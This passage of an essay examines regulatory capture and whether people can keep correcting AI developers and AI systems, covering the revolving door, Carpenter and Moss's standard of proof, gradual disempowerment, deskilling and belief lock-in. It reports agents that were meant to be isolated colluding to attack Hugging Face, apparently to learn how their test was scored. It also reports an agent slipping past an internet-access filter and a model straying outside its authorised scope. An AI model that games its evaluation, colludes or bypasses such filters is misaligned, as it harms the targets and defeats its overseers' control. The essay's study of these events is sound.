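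De Chiara and Schwarz caution that banning such moves would also have drawbacks. An agency that pays badly may struggle to hire able people if a job there rules out better-paid work later. The hope of a private job can also make regulators stricter, if firms prefer to hire people who have proved good at finding faults. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* observes that critics of these moves relied mainly on anecdotes for years, and that researchers have only recently begun to collect data. Carpenter and Moss describe one such anecdote, about a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a run of industry-friendly decisions and joined a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible in this case but not proven.

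Even a regulator with no interest in an industry job may need the industry's information. Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complicated industries such as finance, where a regulator who wants only to serve the public may still have to ask firms how their products work. The resulting rules may favour the firms, but they may also be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the products or leave them unregulated.

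A popular remedy is to divide an industry's supervision among several regulators. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that this would make collusion harder, because each regulator would know less and have less discretion. That should help against corrupt bargains. But where the danger is ignorance, McCarty's analysis suggests that division could make things worse, by spreading scarce expertise more thinly and leaving each agency more dependent on industry insiders. The regulators would then be like the checkers in the last column of the table. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar dependence in AI policy, where lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in what the lawmakers do.

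Regulators can also come to share the industry's outlook, sincerely believing that they serve the public best by doing what the industry recommends. James Kwak, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, calls this cultural capture. The economist Luigi Zingales asks whether something similar happens to academic economists. If it does, the damage could spread widely, because a regulator, a judge and a journalist might all consult the same professors, believing they were getting an independent opinion.

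### What counts as proof

Because the routes are so varied, it is easy to suspect capture everywhere. Any regulation makes some people better off than others, so an investigator who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- state what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that others could show the statement to be wrong;
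- show that policy moved away from it and towards the interests of the industry;
- show that the industry intended this and took action strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A letter from 1892 illustrates the gap between suspecting capture and proving it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising them almost entirely in name, and he expected it to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railways captured the commission. But it records only the prediction of one observer with a stake in the outcome, so it can't show what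 the commission later did.

Olney's reasoning is worth taking seriously, whatever happened to the commission. A weak check can be more useful to an industry than no check, because the public sees that a regulator exists and stops asking for a better one. In terms of the five steps, people notice the harm but assume somebody is already dealing with it.

Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits worth 100 a year and costs 40, for a net gain of 60. If industry influence reduces that gain by 30, the public is still 30 better off than with no rule. This is weak capture. If industry influence reduces it by 70, the public is 10 worse off, and the capture is strong. In symbols, with benefits *B*, costs *K* and losses from capture *C*, capture is strong when

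*B* − *K* − *C* < η

where η is the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having (zero in this example). Strong capture is a reason to abolish the rule or replace it and its agency altogether, while weak capture is a reason to repair them. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

There is still little evidence on how common either kind of capture is. *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (Dal Bó, 2006) called the empirical evidence on capture's causes and consequences scarce, and Moss and Carpenter thought this still broadly correct when they wrote, though less so each year. Research on banks has since added some evidence. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviewed recent studies and judged the findings "consistent with regulatory capture". This falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because findings can be consistent with several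 explanations. How common capture appears also depends on the definition. Dal Bó's broad definition covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and under it capture is very common.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases, because intentions are hard to document. It is especially likely to miss the quiet promise of a future job. So the lack of proven cases of strong capture is only modest evidence that such cases are rare. A high standard is appropriate for accusing someone, or for abolishing an agency that may do some good, but it is less suitable for judging whether a harm can still be corrected. A regulator who sincerely shares the factory's outlook, even if nobody at the factory intended that, will leave the river poisoned just as a bribed one would.

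### The airline regulator that Congress abolished

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) probably comes closest to meeting their standard in the United States. The board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Stigler noted that it had not allowed any new trunk line (a major long-distance airline) since Congress created it in 1938. But Carpenter and Moss say that even in this case, proof of the third part, deliberate and effective action by the airlines, "remains elusive".

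A gap in the board's power helped critics with the first two steps. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the board's permission, and they often charged about half the fare of federally regulated flights of similar length. Travellers could see the difference, and because the planes and fuel were much the same, critics could attribute a good part of it to regulation.

In 1975 a Senate subcommittee led by Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board. Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, testified that the problem was how much discretion the board had and how the board used it. He wanted Congress to change the law. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the board in 1977, and Kahn began to loosen its rules. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. By then new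 airlines had entered the market, so people could check whether deregulation was working.

Established airlines had been protected from new long-distance rivals for forty years, and they lost that protection in about four. The California and Texas fares were crucial because neither the board nor the airlines it protected controlled them. If the board had regulated every flight in the country, its critics would have had to argue about what fares might have been, much like someone who claims today that steam cars could have beaten petrol cars.

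Abolishing the regulator worked because the board's own restrictions were causing the harm. This remedy doesn't suit what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules that restrain them, because abolition would remove the rules that remain. Carpenter and Moss believe that corrosive capture is now probably more common than efforts to expand regulation, and they suggest that strong cases may require a new agency. The US Interior Department did this when it replaced its Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

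However, a new agency with the same instructions as the old one could fail in the same way, even without lobbyists. Christopher Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service found that elected legislators and voters had also pushed the agency toward favoring industry, by giving it aims that could conflict.

### Early fears about AI regulation

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024, when US regulation of AI was barely under way. Most did not believe that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main worry was that future rules would be too weak or never arrive. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies were using their power to set the agenda. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10,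 and control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9.

The study records what informed outsiders feared before the laws and incidents of 2026. Its sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers also showed the interviewees a list of possible channels of influence, which may have raised the counts. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of them included preventing harm, but they otherwise disagreed, so even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet.

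In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then searched for them in 100 news articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. The most common patterns were portraying regulation as stifling innovation, and violating existing laws or interpreting them contentiously.

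These figures show that pressure on policymakers takes many forms, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Articles are more likely to appear after a controversy, and a company can call for less "red tape" without any rule changing. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, told the Scottish political magazine Holyrood that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens losing influence (*AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma*).

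*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the premise that technology companies are the main danger. It argues that they have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would keep out competitors. It adds that other groups, such as lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, might try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income. The warning that a regulator could become too strict for bad reasons is fair, but the argument is less reassuring about corrosive capture, since a company that never asks for protective rules may still work hard to weaken the rules that bind it.

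### Who corrects the AI developers?

Developers run many of the safety tests on their own models, and outsiders often need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. So the first of the five steps, noticing harm, often depends on the developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim was another technology company, which had the skill and the motive to notice. If a harm stayed inside a developer's own systems, or cost each of a hundred million users a few dollars, no outsider would have both the skill and the motive to notice it.

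Tracing the cause went better. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. Readers could compare this account with OpenAI's. But METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning, which developers normally keep on their own computers, so an uncooperative company could have made the investigation much harder.

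Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to reduce this dependence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI pledged to match this. Such evaluators could see much more than a published report contains. Whether they would be independent depends on who pays them and whether they can publish bad news without the company's permission.

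Outside control in the United States is weakest at the decision to act. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone may face the same problem as the lone checker in the checking game. The change doesn't show that anyone captured a regulator, but it does show that a pledge is a weak check when the company that made it can withdraw it.

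The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still help, because a company that publicly broke it would face embarrassing questions. But a company would have the strongest reason to leave under severe competitive pressure, which is when an auditor would be most needed.

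Other governments have given outsiders more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't escape these powers by rewriting its own policy. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, and New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. All these powers are too new to have much of a record.

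The EU has also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amending law that took effect in July 2026. Critics can point to industry lobbying against regulation, and defenders can reply that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Either could explain the delay, so the delay alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

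The fourth step, acting, has worked inside at least one company. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

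These decisions suggest that competition does not always prevent companies from correcting themselves. In Critch's story of automated companies, every board keeps going because its rivals do, but OpenAI stopped part of its work while its rivals were still releasing models. However, it did so after an embarrassing breach of another company and while investigators were watching, so the decisions are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a harm that nobody outside the company had noticed.

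The final step is checking the result. The September incident came less than a month after the largest run had resumed, which suggests that the August measures had not solved the whole problem. OpenAI caught the new failure and responded more strongly, as a working corrective mechanism should. But OpenAI, which loses most from waiting, also decides when to start again, and has said it will do so once it is confident that it has additional safeguards. This step would be more reliable if outside evaluators could publish their findings, and more reliable still if a regulator could refuse to let the work resume.

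### Why a company's support proves little

In California, AI companies have backed auditing bills that would affect them. Their support doesn't by itself show that the bills are bad for the public, though someone who has read Stigler may assume it does. A company might support an audit bill because it expects to pass easily and wants customers to know it. It might also want the same rules to bind less careful rivals, fear a stricter law if this one fails, or expect the paperwork to ruin smaller competitors. Only some of these motives are bad for the public, and outsiders can't tell from a letter of support which ones a company has.

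A rule's effects are no better than its motives as evidence of capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine works than small ones can. US banking reforms after the financial crisis were meant to make banks safer, but compliance cost so much that many small banks left the business. An audit law for AI could likewise protect the public and still favour the largest developers.

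Moss and Carpenter describe a case in which industry support for a decision misled historians. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. The decision limited competition for established stations, and later writers treated it as a classic example of capture. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records, they found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners, who wanted clear reception and did not want to pay more for it.

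An investigator would have to examine the Californian bills in the same way. They would first say what a good audit law would require, such as auditors whom the companies can't choose or dismiss, and then compare the drafts of each bill with its final text. If the first draft had the state appoint the auditors and the final text let each company hire its own, the bill would have moved in the industry's favor. Messages showing that legislators made that change because the companies asked for it would be evidence of capture.

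## Can people lose the ability to correct AI systems without anyone taking it from them?

Capture requires someone to interfere with a check, as the factory does when it funds the town's only laboratory, and an investigator could in principle catch that person. People might also lose the ability to correct a harm without anyone trying to take it from them. Each person could hand a little more work to AI because it is cheaper or better, until together they lack the bargaining power, the skill or the wish to correct the harm.

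### Why institutions serve people

The argument about bargaining power comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which starts by observing that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, though with many exceptions. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of it happens because institutions can't run without people. Even a dictatorship needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has some reason to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content. If AI could do their work, that reason would weaken, even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

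Suppose a country's households earn 100, pay 30 in tax and keep 70. If they all stop work in protest, the government loses its 30. Now suppose AI does the work, the firms that own it pay 100 in tax, and the government keeps 30 and gives the households 70. The households can spend as much as before, but a strike no longer reduces the government's revenue, and the government can end a protest by withholding the 70.

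Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and in culture. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms mostly employ people to make things for people. As wages shrink, firms have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

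Harmful ideas have needed living people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such a belief spreading after those communities are gone. A small, early example in the paper is Sydney, a moody, hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could be prompted into the same persona with a few lines of text.

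Government, culture and the economy can keep one another in check, as when a government regulates firms or public opinion restrains a government. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent their profits on changing both the law and public attitudes. Using one system to make up for a failure in another can also create a new weakness. In the household example, redistribution replaces lost wages but makes everyone dependent on the government's goodwill.

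The steps of the argument have very different support:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and governments broadly serve people | Observed, with many exceptions |
| They do so partly because they need people's work and cooperation | Inferred from history |
| AI will become a cheaper substitute for most of that work | Forecast |
| Institutions that need people less will serve them less | Forecast, by analogy with states that live on oil |
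| Economy, culture and government will weaken one another | Observed in single cases; forecast as the overall direction |
| People will lose their influence permanently | Forecast |

The argument depends most on its fourth step. Political scientists call countries "rentier states" when their governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. These governments often answer less to the public, which supports the argument. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Pensioners also count against the argument, since they supply little labour yet do well in many democracies because they vote. Deliberate control can evidently survive some loss of economic usefulness. But both cases come from a world that still runs on human work, so they don't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

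*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests a small part of the argument in a simple simulated grid world, where an AI assistant helps one person while a second person, the bystander, acts nearby. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the generated settings. When it tried to maximise its user's power to affect the world, the figure was 27%. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. The bystander lost influence because the assistant's objective left them out. A grid world has no voters or courts, though, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a society.

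### Would people notice in time?

Owning AI might not be enough for people to keep their power. The podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out to a guest who defends the argument that if humans own every AI system and collect the profits, they needn't lose any income. The guest thought ordinary competition would cause a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Broad ownership would still be a good defense against absolute disempowerment for as long as governments protected it, but it is a weaker defense against relative disempowerment, because a shareholder who depends on a government to enforce his claims has income but not necessarily leverage.

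The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle hard problems better and so increase people's real control over events. This is a fair point, since someone who hires a good lawyer gets more of what they want by letting the lawyer decide things. But the client can dismiss the lawyer, so the objection works if people can take their decisions back when the results turn bad.

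One commenter in the discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* thinks that the problem would be solved by corrigibility, which means that AI helps people to correct it, or at least doesn't resist. Another commenter calls current technical plans necessary but not sufficient. Corrigibility, at least in the ordinary sense, would ensure that a correction worked once people ordered it. But somebody would still have to order it, and the boards in Critch's story of automated companies had competitive reasons not to.

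The post also raises the question of why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. People may notice the danger of a sudden takeover only when it's too late, but a gradual loss ought to leave them time to react. Jedlička (2026) develops this into a sociological critique in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

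Jedlička also considers a single worldwide loss of influence less likely than different outcomes in different countries, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese government keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. A country that keeps people in charge would make correction easier elsewhere by giving other countries something to compare themselves with. But Kulveit and colleagues had already raised the concern that countries which give up the economic gains of AI will fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people have least influence.

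They discuss regulation, protest and redistribution and argue that each could fail, so the charge that gradual scenarios ignore opposing forces is too strong in their case. But they have not shown that such efforts would usually fail, and Jedlička is right that people rarely stay passive when a technology threatens their livelihoods. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

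*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a personal essay by one of the paper's authors, responds to critics by arguing that proposed solutions tend to move the hard part of the problem to where it goes unexamined. For example, when someone points out that the economy will stop needing people, the answer is that the government will look after them, with no account of why it would. Checking any proposal for this flaw is useful, though the essay doesn't prove that every proposal has it. A constitution that guaranteed each citizen a share of AI profits would still need someone to enforce it, but existing constitutions need that too.

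I think the pessimists' strongest point is about timing. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so workers have the most leverage early on, when the harm is smallest and hardest to see.

### When everyone stops checking

People could also keep their formal power and lose the skill to use it. In Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, people choose between checking what an AI system produces and delegating, which means accepting the output with little or no scrutiny. Delegating saves effort, and anyone who keeps checking while most others delegate falls behind. Hila calls the resulting equilibrium "delegation lock-in" and adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to describe it. The value of a practice to each person who follows it is

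*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *n* is the number of people who follow the practice, *P*(*n*) is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort required, and *r* is what each person gains from every user of the same practice. Arthur supplied the last term. Hila adds that quality can fall as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and fewer people can recognise them. Hila doesn't estimate these quantities from data, so the formula describes what could happen.

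Suppose there are 100 users, delegating has a cost of 1 and a quality of 10 − 0.06*n*, and *r* is 0.02. Checking gives 5 (for example, a quality of 10 for an effort of 2) plus the same gain from others who check. The bottom row shows what happens if people lose some of their skill and checking gives only 3, perhaps because it now takes an effort of 3 and achieves a quality of 9.

| A person who | All others check | All others delegate |
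|---|---|---|
| delegates | about 10 | 6 |
| checks, with full skill | 7 | about 5 |
| checks, after losing skill | 5 | about 3 |

When people have full skill, this is a social dilemma, like the second version of the checking game, and a fine of just over 3 for delegating would keep everyone checking.

Once people have lost skill, a complete return to checking gives each of them only 5, less than the 6 they get by delegating, so a vote to go back would fail even if everybody understood the game. Holding people to the agreement would also take a fine of about 5 instead of 3. By the definition used here, universal delegation is no longer a harmful equilibrium in the short run, because people can't immediately reach a better one. Yet each person has 1 point less than at the start, and nobody can recover it by changing behaviour, alone or together.

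People could regain the skill of checking by practising. If everyone checks and the value of checking recovers by half a point a year, they receive 5 in the first year, then 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. They make up their early losses by the end of the fifth year and gain a point a year after that. This requires patience, and somebody has to stop people from delegating in the meantime. Recovery may be impossible if the last people who could teach the skill have died.

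The result depends heavily on how much harm each delegator does. If each lowers quality by less than 0.05 instead of 0.06, universal delegation is worth more than 7, and people have simply adopted a good tool. If each lowers it by more than about 0.07, universal delegation is worth less than the 5 that a lone skilled checker gets, so some people start checking again. At 0.08, the group settles with about three quarters delegating and a quarter checking. Hila thinks such a mixture is plausible because some people care about understanding or reliability for its own sake. Hila also notes that delegation lock-in can become unstable as errors accumulate.

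Losing the skill to check can remove this way out. At 0.08, each person gets 4 when everyone delegates. A skilled person would get 5 by checking and would start, but a person who has lost the skill would get only 3 and would not. The outcome depends on whether errors become obvious before people forget how to catch them. If they do, a quarter of the group keeps checking and stays in practice, but if people lose the skill first, nobody starts checking in response to the same errors.

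### What relying on AI does to skill

Hila asserts that delegation wears away people's ability to judge results but offers no measurements. Budzyń and colleagues provide some from medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

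If the AI caused the whole fall, it made doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations about a fifth worse at detection without its help within months. In the worked example, a fall of a fifth would reduce checking from 5 to about 4, just enough to remove the immediate gain from going back. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, and workload or the mix of patients may have changed over the same period.

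Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with their maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students with no AI. In an exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam.

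In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. Programmers who used the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code.

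People can lose skill, or fail to acquire it, after brief use of AI, but the effect depends heavily on how they use it. The two experiments lasted hours or weeks, and none of the three studies measured how quickly lost skill returns, which matters most for whether the loss is permanent. A doctor might recover after a month of practice, but a profession that stops training people to work unaided could take a generation. Nobody has yet observed a profession in that position for long enough to know.

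### When people stop wanting to correct

Even skilled people will correct a harm only if they believe it is there. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models could entrench false beliefs by repeating people's own opinions back to them. Models learn from what people write, people take advice from models, and the next models learn from what those people write.

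Suppose 100 people want to know how dangerous a food additive is. Each regularly gets a little evidence of their own, which is noisy but right on average. They tell an AI system what they think and how sure they are. The system combines their answers and reports the result, and each person treats the report as new evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion. They become more confident without having learnt anything, then tell the system they are more confident, and it includes that higher confidence in its next report.

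Whether this echo grows or fades depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. With *N* participants including the AI, each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If both weights are 0.09, the multiplier for 100 people is 0.81, so the recycled confidence fades and the group finds the truth. If both weights are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and the recycled confidence grows about 14,000-fold in 50 trips. Real evidence accumulates only in proportion to time, so it soon has almost no influence, and the group settles on whatever belief the early errors favored. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to reach the truth if the multiplier is 1 or less and certain to miss it otherwise.

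The lock-in lasts only while trust stays high, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as irreversible. In the model, everyone's private evidence keeps pointing to the right answer. If people later reduced their trust enough to bring the multiplier below 1, the old echo would fade and they would find the truth. But by then they are extremely confident and see no reason to trust the system less. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another and never realise that the system learnt from them. Qiu and colleagues mention other things that would help, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. They also note that people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large *N* doesn't guarantee a large multiplier.

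To see whether something similar happens with beliefs expressed in words, they simulated 100 people using GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy of the model acted as an expert authority. It read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to a level of trust the researchers had set. On all four questions, the opinions started spread out and ended up clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

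This is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise and gave them no new facts that might have changed their views. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment converged without any authority, so the result may come more from language models' tendency to conform than from the loop.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from it and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion.

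The simplest prediction was that diversity would fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The researchers also tested whether the trend bent downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learnt from more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change wasn't due to different people arriving. All six versions of this test pointed towards lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short (*p* = 0.07).

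Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. People may bring a narrower range of tasks to a new version because it is good at those tasks. The messages record what people asked about, which may differ from what they believe. The study also did not test whether any belief was false or had become harder to change. The mathematics is sound and the loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the loop locking a real population into an error.

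### Does a harm count if nobody recognises it?

If the loop did work as Qiu and colleagues fear, people might live with a harm and sincerely report that nothing was wrong. This can happen without AI. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen discusses a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. The widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen attributed their answers to having learnt to expect little rather than to better health.

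Their illnesses harmed them whether or not they complained. A poisoned river likewise harms the townspeople who drink from it, even if they believe the water is clean. They want to be healthy and are wrong about the water, so by their own standards they are suffering a harm that has not been corrected.

Cases in which people have changed what they want are harder to judge. Suppose a man comes to prefer an AI companion to his friends. He may have thought about it and found that he is happier, or the companion may have been designed to make him feel that other people are a nuisance. He would give the same survey answers in either case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, treats deferring to a model as disempowering only when it has harmful effects, such as leaving someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't authentically their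 own.

It is hard to judge whether a preference is authentic, because nobody chooses their upbringing. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. They still think it possible to compare how well people fare under different cultures. One reasonable test is whether someone would keep a preference after learning how they came to have it. The man who thought it over would probably keep his companion, while the man whose companion had turned him against his friends might be angry. The test is fallible, but it is better than accepting every reported preference or letting outsiders overrule people whenever they think they know best. Outsiders' claims to know best have been used to excuse a great deal of coercion.

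People don't correct a harm that nobody recognises, but they still could if they came to recognise it. Some Chinese families began to want a way out of footbinding once reformers told them that women elsewhere didn't bind their feet. For a harm to stay unrecognised, people would have to lose all knowledge of the alternatives, or become unable to care how those alternatives differ from what they have. They could lose that knowledge by accident, as their opinions gradually converged. Making them unable to care would probably take deliberate effort, for instance by a ruler with the means to create a population that approves of him.

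## Could advanced AI close the remaining ways out?

A ruler who could design a population that approved of him would have little to fear from persuasion, but invaders, inventions, mutinies and his own death could still threaten his rule. *AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes a detailed case that advanced AI could deal with these threats too. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. It says little about how likely anyone is to build one.

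Such an institution would have to keep an exact record of its goal, continue to pursue that goal, and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Past governments have managed none of these for long.

### What has ended regimes so far

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down governments or changed their direction, and suggest what might remove each.

| Cause | Example | What might remove it |
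|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government, or something close to one |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems that don't age, or medicine that stops people ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | An end to major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
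| Rebellion | Armies join a coup or let it proceed | AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials |

The first remedy, a world government, is mainly political. It would have no foreign power to invade it and no richer neighbour to be compared with. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that such comparisons made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system. But someone would have to create a world government, and the paper claims only that this is feasible if a large enough part of the world wants it.

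The evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when the essay came out, suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power for reasons other than ageing, while a party that outlives its leaders can change course whenever one of them dies.

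New inventions can favour some values over others, as farming favoured hierarchical societies over more equal ones. That kind of advantage would hardly matter to a group that already controlled nearly all the weapons, factories and computers.

AGI makes the most difference to rebellion. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or can stand aside during a coup. If obedient machines replaced them, rebels could no longer hope for defectors and would have to defeat the regime's forces outright.

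Nobody yet knows how to build machines that obedient. The paper acknowledges that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another. It predicts that this will change with enough time and effort, because developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises, may learn to read its reasoning directly, and don't have to give it competing desires for status or survival. This is a forecast, and much work remains. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model because it strayed outside its authorised scope.

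However, people might not be free to correct things if alignment isn't solved. If developers kept building more AI systems, and more capable ones, without solving it, AI with goals nobody chose could end up in charge. The objection gives reason to doubt that a ruler will get the lasting regime he wants, but it doesn't show that people will keep control.

### Storing a goal without errors

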